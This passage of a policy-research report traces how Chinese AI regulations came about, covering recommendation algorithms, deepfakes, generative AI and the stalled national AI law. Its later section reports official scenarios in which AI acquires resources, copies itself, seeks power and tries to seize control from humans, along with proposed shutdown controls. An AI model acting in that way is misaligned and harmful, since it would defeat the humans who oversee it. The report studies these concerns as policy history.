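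Xi's priorities and Party ideology come next. They determine whether officials see a change as a problem, and what kind. For example, a party that wants one public account of events will see a threat in a news app that gives every reader different headlines, even if the app is a commercial success. Sheehan found no sign that Xi managed the details of AI rules. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for these rules, which also lack the uncompromising style of policies he ran closely, such as zero-Covid. Sheehan adds that officials still won't contradict Xi's stated wishes.

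The problem then enters the "world of ideas", where academics, think tank researchers, journalists and company lobbyists argue about causes and remedies. Sheehan calls this layer the most complex and often the most consequential. He found the debate on AI unusually open for China, perhaps because the questions were new and technical and because ministries and state companies did not yet have interests to defend. The scholars he singles out include Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

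The bureaucracy is the last layer, and it turns proposals into regulatory text. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) describes the steps the CAC appears to have followed. One of its bureaus writes a draft with outside help. The CAC's other bureaus comment on the draft, and then other ministries comment. The CAC publishes it for public comment, revises it, sends it to the ministries again and issues the final version, often co-signed by other agencies.

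More than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation. Some only offer general ideas or comments, while others draft passages. The head of the responsible bureau may rely on experts they already know, so a professor's access can depend on which bureau is in charge. The CAC's legal bureau seems to have drafted the first two AI regulations, and its cybersecurity bureau the third.

Sheehan admits that the funnel is tidier than the reality. Ideas "pinball" between the layers, and each regulation has its own history.

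### What the method can and cannot show

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He splits a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for earlier uses of each in state media, academic work and company reports. Unusual phrases help because their first appearance is easy to date. He also spoke to advisers who took part in the drafting, but he says most of it happened in private. He can often show where an idea first became public and when it appeared in a rule, but he usually has to infer what happened in between.

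Someone who starts from finished rules will find the proposals that officials adopted but miss most of the ones they ignored. The public record of internal references has the same bias towards success stories. Advisers may also remember their role as larger than it was.

Sheehan studied CAC rules on algorithms and AI services that the public uses. The CAC knew a great deal about controlling online content but had limited legal and technical expertise on AI, so it needed outside experts. Professors may have less influence on ministries that have plenty of their own specialists.

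### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms choose what each user of an app sees. Academics play no part in Sheehan's account of the Party's early quarrel with them, which began with Jinri Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded with an editorial insisting that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. The newspaper's website published three hostile articles on consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

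They became useful when the CAC wanted to turn its displeasure into rules. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutes that CAICT leads in practice, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with academics and companies, wrote an industry pledge and drafted technical requirements. By 2020 the alliance had turned those requirements into a certification for news recommendation systems.

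In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of issues for legislation. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them onto the list. The CAC published a draft regulation on 27 August 2021, signed the final version with three other agencies on 31 December, and put it into force on 1 March 2022.

Much of the regulation concerns content. Companies must, for example, manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect "mainstream value orientations". But the regulation also requires companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest, which has no obvious connection to the CAC's usual work. This clause is the best evidence that academic research affected a Chinese AI rule.

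Sun Ping and other sociologists had spent years surveying food-delivery riders, whose routes, deadlines and pay depended on the delivery companies' algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article on how the deadlines drove riders to run red lights and ride against the traffic. The article caused a public outcry against Meituan and Ele.me, the two dominant delivery companies. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies told them to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The CAC's draft a month later included the clause on workers, and advisers who had helped to draft the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason.

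People who were involved rarely confirm that public debate led to a rule. Even so, the sociologists had been publishing for some time before officials acted, and their findings became urgent only after a magazine article and public anger. The State Council had also asked for changes before the CAC published its draft, so the CAC may have been responding to its superiors as well as the public. The riders gained no say over the algorithms, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes while regulators wrote rules to protect riders.

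A clause against using algorithms for unfair competition has a different origin. It appeared only in the final version, when the competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, joined as a signatory. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for it.

The regulation's most lasting invention was the algorithm registry, where companies must file information about any algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The earliest public call for such a registry that Sheehan found came in 2016 from Liu Deliang, a law professor. A student had died after bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could know whether Baidu had altered its search results for money.

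Years later, during the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Either suggestion may have influenced the CAC, but its officials could easily have thought of a registry themselves. China has long kept registries for everything from construction projects to websites, and the CAC had already created one for blockchains in 2019.

The finished registry also differs from what Liu wanted. He called for companies to disclose their algorithms so that society could supervise them, but the CAC publishes only a short description of each one and withholds the details, including the training datasets and a security self-assessment. The registry covers companies' algorithms but not the state's, whereas New York's directory helps residents supervise their government.

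### Deepfakes and "deep synthesis"

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or sound made with AI, became a public issue in China in February 2019. An internet user called "Face Change Bro" put the face of the actress Yang Mi onto another actress in a 1994 television series, and the clip went viral. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature proposed a ban on using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness, and said that "some ministries" had raised the problem. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. By November the CAC and two other agencies had issued rules requiring labels on fake video and audio.

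The committee that the CAC had set up through the industry alliance also worked on deepfakes, collecting examples from companies and developing ways to test detection software. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, for instance by New York University or the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Some of the ideas that Chinese experts brought to officials may therefore have come from abroad.

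The regulation's central term, "deep synthesis", came from Tencent Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the company behind WeChat. In May 2020 the institute published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and unfair to a useful technology, proposed "deep synthesis" instead, and advised governments not to rush into regulation. State media had never used "deep synthesis" before. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC's draft of 28 January 2022 used "deep synthesis". The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed the final regulation on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

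The term was so rare that Tencent's report very probably influenced the regulation, though Sheehan could not establish how. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the term, or officials may have picked it up from the policy debate. But Tencent did not get the tolerant approach it had asked for. The regulation requires providers to label generated content, review users' prompts and the results, and in some cases carry out security assessments.

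The report may even have hurt Tencent. Regulators had worried mainly about face swaps, but Tencent described many other kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology was. The regulation covers those too, including text, though the CAC may have planned this wide scope anyway. Sheehan does not trace any of the regulation's main ideas to a Chinese academic, except the registry, which is also in the rules on recommendation algorithms.

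### How the generative AI rules changed between April and July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the three agencies signed the deep synthesis regulation. The regulation already covered generated text, but its drafters had been thinking of deepfakes, and CAC officials judged it insufficient for chatbots. They published a draft of new rules on 11 April 2023. In July the CAC and six other bodies, including the NDRC and the Ministry of Education, issued interim measures, which took effect on 15 August. Sheehan called the July text "significantly less restrictive".

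| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Interim measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
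| Training data | Providers must ensure its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Intellectual property | Training data must not contain infringing material | Training must not infringe the rights of others |
| Security assessment and registration | Every provider, before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
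| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must remove the content and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No fines of their own; penalties follow existing laws |
| Political values | Content must reflect "core socialist values" | Same requirement |

Sheehan's papers describe an intense debate over this draft, in which scholars, companies and officials discussed how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. But the papers do not credit any particular change to a particular person, so the changes themselves are the only clues to who influenced them.

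The draft's accuracy standards were technically unrealistic. Language models sometimes invent facts, and developers train them on text from millions of websites, which nobody can check in full. University scientists and company engineers had the same reasons to object, so it is impossible to tell from the softer wording which group persuaded the CAC. The research exemption helped both university and corporate laboratories. Companies had the most to gain from the removal of the fines and the three-month deadline.

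Other ministries are at least as likely as academics to be the source of the changes. The CAC issued the April draft alone. The NDRC and MOST also signed the July text, which added passages supporting chips, shared computing power and public training data. These are closer to the responsibilities of those two ministries than to the CAC's. The competition regulator probably added a clause to the earlier regulation in the same way. Sheehan also writes that technological and economic shifts in those months were changing how the state weighed political security against AI development.

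Nobody won a relaxation of political control. In practice, regulators also took back some of what they had conceded. They began to accept a company's registration only once they were satisfied with its model, so registration worked much like a licence. In October 2023 a standards body proposed that each training dataset contain less than 4 percent objectionable content and that a model respond acceptably to over 90 percent of sensitive prompts. Comparing the two texts alone therefore overstates the critics' success.

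### The scholars' drafts of a national AI law

All three regulations are departmental rules, which agencies can issue without the legislature. That limits their use in court, according to Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an article in the prosecutors' newspaper (Zhong, 2026). A court can use the generative AI measures to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as a direct legal basis for deciding whether it infringed a copyright. Such questions need a law or guidance from the highest court.

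Legal scholars began drafting an AI law before the government had published any draft. In August 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a single national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products that would need a licence, while other products would only have to register. In March 2024, the China University of Political Science and Law and its partners released a draft that reserved the strictest duties for "critical AI", such as very large models and systems used in essential infrastructure. It also gave developers more freedom to train on copyrighted works.

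In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three institutes published another draft AI law. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), that it protects users' rights through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Professors can thus write companies' arguments into a draft law. If a provision based on those arguments became law, an outsider might credit the university with an idea that came from business.

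### Why there is still no law

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans but dropped it from its 2025 plan, promising only to "advance legislation for the sound development" of AI. Geopolitechs reported that Zhang Linghan, who had helped to write the March 2024 draft, pointed out the change in the newspaper *Legal Daily* in May 2025. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, also described a shift away from a standalone law. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article directs the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies.

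Plans for an AI law returned in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reported a similar promise from Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature's Standing Committee. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The journalist Phoebe Zhang wrote in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future of technology?* (2026) that China had confirmed a "comprehensive law" for the first time. The State Council had already promised an AI law in 2023, though the word "comprehensive" may have been new.

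The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It directed the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and made any deliberation depend on circumstances, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026).

NDRC officials have since promised twice to speed up work on an AI law. The commission's spokesman did so on 31 July, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head, spoke of a "basic, comprehensive" law and separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks the next day and noted that China still had no national AI law. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft might appear by 2024.

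The professors did not all want a law quickly, so the delay was not simply a defeat for them. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where colleagues had written the 2023 draft, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should continue with rules for separate fields and pass a unified law when conditions were ripe. He said the government would first need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work. These conditions are so general that an official could almost always claim they had not been met. Zhong likewise found an initial consensus among scholars against passing one all-embracing law in a single step.

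Because scholars took both sides, almost any timetable would have matched someone's advice. Zhi's advice also resembled what the government had been doing since 2021, so he may have been explaining its policy more than trying to change it.

The details of the NDRC's November statement also match some academic proposals. Wang promised companies transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where they can test products under relaxed rules, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Zhi had recommended sandboxes in July, and the Zhejiang draft had taken up companies' complaints about compliance a few weeks before Wang spoke. But the European Union's AI Act already provides for sandboxes. And the State Council had decided to speed up the law five months before the Zhejiang draft appeared, so the professors may have been following the government's schedule.

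Meanwhile, a national AI law is becoming a little less urgent as regulators, and now the courts, settle some of the questions it might have answered. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, according to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. Under these provisions, courts should normally hold someone liable for harm from AI only if that person was at fault, unless existing law is stricter. Developers may generally train models on personal information that people have lawfully made public, within reasonable limits and if the person has not objected.

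The CAC had finished its generative AI rules only about eight months after ChatGPT's release. It wanted those rules, could issue them with a handful of other agencies, and lacked expertise that professors could supply. A national law requires agreement among many more bodies and could take powers away from some of them. Professors who draft a clause creating a single national AI office cannot make the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT give up their authority to it. Zhang Linghan had a finished draft and about as much standing in this debate as a legal scholar could hope for, but the State Council still took the law off its plan.

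An official draft would allow a better test of the scholars' influence on the law's content. Sandboxes or help for small firms would be weak evidence, because many people have asked for them. A separate category of "critical AI" would be stronger evidence, especially if its definition followed the scholars' wording. A single AI office would be stronger still, since the existing regulators have good reason to oppose it.

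## How did concern about losing control of AI enter official documents?

Legal scholars tried and failed to get a national AI law, but a concern shared by a smaller group of Chinese scientists entered official documents. They feared loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction and nobody can readily stop it. In 2021 a government advisory committee included human control in a set of ethical norms. In September 2024 TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, described an AI system trying to seize power. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

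The scientists raised the problem early and probably supplied some of the language. But China's wish to take part in international talks explains the creation of CnAISDA better than the scientists' warnings do. The progress of AI models explains most of what officials added after 2024. So far, few if any of the official texts legally require companies to prevent loss of control.

### The scientists and their arguments

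Some Chinese technical experts have worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao heads the university's College of AI and is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists write joint warnings. He has been just as blunt within China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

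Xue Lan, a policy scholar also at Tsinghua, runs the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. In 2024 he, Yao and others warned in *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it and no country can provide it alone.

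Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that ranked this danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models.

Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua. In 2019 she led the drafting of AI principles that included controllability. In a February 2025 article she called on the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. But she also disputed a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, about powerful open-source models. She conceded that such models are easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems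 easier to find. Many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so her position also suited Chinese industry.

Singer and colleagues describe this group as a minority in a policy community that cares mostly about development and competitiveness. But the group's members had unusually good access, and some sat on the committees that wrote official guidance.

### The first official wording

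Xue chaired an expert committee under MOST that published "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" in 2021. The norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Academics clearly put the idea into this official text, because their own committee issued it. The norms were "soft law", guidance that companies could ignore without breaking a regulation. Sheehan finds that principles from MOST's expert committees continued to influence the wording of later documents, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

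In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Committee did not specify the risks, but it listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

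Two months later, on 9 September 2024, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists loss of control last among 26 risks. In the committee's English version, "there is a risk of AI" acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes this as China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control. In CNA's account, the drafters wrote only that such behaviour "could not be ruled out", which is a little weaker than the official English.

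The framework lists loss of control as an ethical risk, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, childbirth and education. Its other risks include AI helping people without expertise to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also lists foreign export restrictions as a safety risk, because a country's AI systems may fail if it cannot buy chips and software. The framework is not binding. TC260 presented it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus at home and abroad.

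### AI in emergency planning

In September 2024 Yao, Xue and other scientists from several countries asked governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". TC260 published a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services that December. In February 2025 the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security, among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention".

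In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering an AI catastrophe on the scale of a major natural disaster. They may be right, but one entry on the list is weak evidence, because the list also includes data security, and data breaches rarely kill anyone.

TC260's guide, issued in final form in September 2025, covers more ordinary incidents. It sorts them into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. Its examples include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. It recommends that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and it divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

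Those four phases come from China's Emergency Response Law, which covers disasters of every kind, so officials were applying an existing procedure to a new type of incident. The Central Committee had placed AI safety alongside pandemics two months before the scientists' appeal, and the draft guide came three months after the appeal. The appeal may have encouraged officials to continue, but it probably did not give them the idea.

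Neither document creates a binding duty for AI developers to prevent loss of control. The national plan is mainly for government bodies, and TC260's guide consists of recommendations.

### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT released the second version of the framework on 15 September 2025. CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The new version keeps the structure of the first but adds detail throughout, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standards project SESEC. The framework's acknowledgements include state technical institutes, universities, leading laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei, as Sheehan and Singer report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

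The passage on loss of control became more dramatic. The drafters now wrote that AI might make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, and might then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. Their proposed response changed even more. They added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the governing principles. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and the drafters wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, they suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to let an operator shut a system down.

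In the preface, the drafters justified the update by writing that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", citing reasoning models and small, capable open-source models that almost anyone can run. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes two specialists who thought the change important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called it a "major leap" from preventing individual risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, believed the new principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so his enthusiasm is better evidence of how the regulator wanted people to read the document than of independent expert opinion.

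Loss of control is still one of nearly thirty risks in the new version. The drafters also added warnings about falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the electricity, land and water that data centres consume. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the regulators' main concern. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control over AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Official institutions can therefore include the risk in their documents without treating it as urgent.

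Some of the language may have been for foreign readers. TC260 published both versions in English, and the stated purpose of the first was to implement a diplomatic initiative. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was domestic. The CAC released version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN, China presented a different plan, which invited other countries to copy its approach to spreading AI through the economy.

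### From the framework to standards

The framework matters mostly because TC260 turns parts of it into technical standards. In January 2025, four months after the first version, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed. It has since finished some of them, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days after that version's release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard.

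TC260 has also set up WG9, a working group on AI safety and security. Sheehan reports that the group is leading work on many of the standards based on the framework's list of risks. The group is still new, but he expects it to become important in how the party-state understands and handles the most advanced AI.

TC260's 2025 standard for generative AI services is officially "recommended", but it affects companies because it sets out what the compulsory assessment before launch should cover. Its 31 risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A company can therefore pass this assessment, the main test for Chinese chatbots, without showing that anyone could stop its model if it misbehaved.

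That has begun to change for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It calls for developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final decision. The policy's legal force is unclear from press reports. CNA calls the provisions "rules", while NDTV, an Indian broadcaster carrying a Reuters report, calls them "guidelines".

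By September 2026 China had also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The finished standard would be binding, so how strictly it requires developers to be able to stop an agent would be better evidence of official priorities than either version of the framework.

Searching these texts for "loss of control" overstates their concern about losing control of AI, because they also use the phrase for other risks. TC260 used it in 2024 for a self-driving car or medical system that fails after misuse or an attack. In 2025 it also wrote of "loss of control" over knowledge about weapons, meaning that terrorists could obtain it. The 2026 policy mentions "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and the phrase there seems closer to describing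 a malfunctioning agent than an AI system that seeks power.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, although China had held it since 2018. He asked his audience "How to get along with thinking machines?", according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). In the second of his four observations on AI, which was about risk, he said AI must always be under human control, according to ECNS's summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that he also called for laws, technological warning and emergency response systems.

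Most of this came from earlier documents. Xi had asked for warning and emergency systems at the April 2025 study session, and Xue's committee had written almost the same words about human control in 2021. Xi also told officials to watch both "intrinsic and derivative" risks, in NDTV's translation. Both versions of the framework have a category for inherent risks, and version 2.0 added a separate one for derivative risks. Xi's speechwriters may have worked from the framework or from internal papers with the same vocabulary. Either way, the wording probably reached him through the bureaucracy, whoever first thought of it.

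The speech also had diplomatic aims. In the same passage that addressed human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report (Ng and Chan, 2026), gave this complaint prominence. Xi also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries and headquarters in Shanghai, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described the event as a crucial chance for Beijing to present an alternative model of AI development as tension with the United States grew.

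A speech by Xi makes it safer for an official to spend time and money on human control of AI, and harder for a colleague to dismiss the subject as a foreign worry, although it does not create legal duties for companies.

### How the specialists got an association instead of an institute

CnAISDA's origins go back to November 2023, when Britain invited governments to a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain included China despite criticism, and China signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce AI safety institutes, government bodies to study and test advanced models. Several Chinese specialists wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, raised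 the subject. The same month, Zeng announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network".

The Chinese specialists' proposal then became somewhat more urgent, because the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Beijing did not want to be left out, and without an institute it could not expect an invitation. The bureaucracy debated the proposal through the late summer and autumn.

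Sheehan was told that parts of the government competed to own the new body. Other groups made bids too, with institutions appearing in Beijing and Shanghai and several websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, five months before CnAISDA launched, Zeng showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Either Zeng already knew of an official plan, or officials adopted a name that he was using.

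The November meeting produced no announcement. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, hosted by Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. It is made up of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT institute with little previous role in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or represent industrial development to balance the safety specialists.

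Singer and colleagues think the government chose an association because this let it avoid picking a winner and keep its options open. Sheehan's account of the contest suggests that an association may also have been the only form every rival could accept. He and others were told that the association comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. Fu Ying said only that it had government support.

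The aims in CnAISDA's documents exceed its powers. At the launch, its founders called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten human existence. But in June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget, and the association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but the order is reversed in Chinese.

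The association has done a little work within China. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference where Chinese companies updated their voluntary, non-binding safety pledge of the previous December, and five more companies signed. In the updated passage, they promised to assess the risk that people could misuse AI in "frontier fields". The passage does not address systems that escape control.

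CnAISDA may also have a rival for its main job of representing China abroad. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned world AI organisation would replace it. Xi has since launched that organisation, but an international body with 29 members could coexist with a Chinese research association. In 2026 Sheehan still thought it unclear whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members. If it closed, Yao and Xue would keep their posts, contacts and most of their influence.

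### Which explanation fits which step?

Academics, diplomacy, foreign examples and better AI models could each have brought concern about losing control of AI into official documents. These explanations overlap, because the academics learned of foreign policies at diplomatic meetings and worried about the same models as everyone else. But some steps in the process fit one explanation much better than the others.

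| Step | Legal force | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Soft law | Academics, whose committee issued them |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Not binding | Academics for the scenario (likely); diplomacy for part of the purpose |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | For government bodies; no specific duty on developers | China's existing emergency system, more than any of the four |
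| CnAISDA, February 2025 | No regulatory power | Diplomacy, with a foreign model and Chinese advocates |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Not binding | Better models |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Unclear; press reports differ | Better models |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Political direction, no legal duty | Diplomacy for the occasion; earlier official texts for the wording |
| Agent safety standard, in drafting by September 2026 | Mandatory once in force | Better models |

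Diplomacy explains CnAISDA well. The debate started in earnest as an international meeting approached, and the association introduced itself in Paris and built a website for foreigners. China also seems to have cared how other governments treated it. Chinese leaders felt they had been invited to Bletchley at the last minute and sent a vice minister, whereas they were invited to Paris early and sent a vice premier. But diplomacy doesn't explain why the government also drafted standards for Chinese companies' AI agents.

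Some Chinese measures followed foreign examples. CnAISDA's founders listed evaluation, research and standard-setting as the work of safety institutes, largely the functions Britain had given its own. Chinese companies adopted their safety pledge some months after AI developers made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. But imitation cannot explain why Chinese texts on loss of control became stronger in 2025, because other governments were moving the other way. When France and India announced their institutes that January, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle seven months later.

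Progress in AI models fits that timing. TC260 cited it as the reason for the new version, and the policy on agents followed once companies were offering AI that could act on its own. The AI incidents of summer 2026 gave officials further reason to worry. But this progress cannot explain the 2021 norms, which came out a year before ChatGPT. It also doesn't explain why Chinese officials wrote about losing control of AI, since French and Indian officials saw the same progress and wrote about other risks.

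Academics probably helped bring the concern about losing control of AI into the first framework. Yao, Xue and Zeng had warned about it for years before 2024, and the framework's scenario resembles their warnings more than the CAC's usual concerns about content. TC260 also gathered opinions from across the AI community while drafting the framework. Sheehan and Singer don't identify who proposed the sentence about AI seizing control, and neither does Geopolitechs, so the evidence for academic influence is circumstantial. Officials may also have needed little persuasion because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control.

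Geopolitechs is more sceptical, judging in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little effect on policy. That still looks right for binding law. Academics seem to have had more influence on technical documents, which TC260 can revise every year and which demand little of other ministries.

Zhang and colleagues, several of them at Chinese universities, have now made a more demanding proposal, that regulators should require "frontier safety policies". Under these, a developer would commit in advance to test its models for dangerous abilities and to take set precautions if it finds them. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a voluntary template for such policies in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. If China made the policies compulsory, the scholars could point to a specific, dated proposal as evidence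 of their influence. But California and New York have already passed laws of this kind, so it would be hard to rule out that China was copying them.

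## How much do companies influence policy, and on which questions?

Chinese AI developers would have to write and follow the safety policies that Zhang and colleagues propose, so they have more at stake than the scholars do. They also have more money and engineers than any university institute. Yet they could not protect themselves when the party-state cracked down on the technology industry in 2020, and there is no sign that they have persuaded it to relax political control over content. They have more influence on practical questions, such as which chips they may import, where they may test a driverless car and what a technical standard requires. Officials tend to accommodate companies on these questions when their needs match an existing state goal.

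Academics seem to have more influence than companies on the drafting of regulations and the debate on extreme risks. But some of the best-known academics have founded companies or help to run state laboratories that build models, so the two groups are hard to separate.

### How companies reach officials

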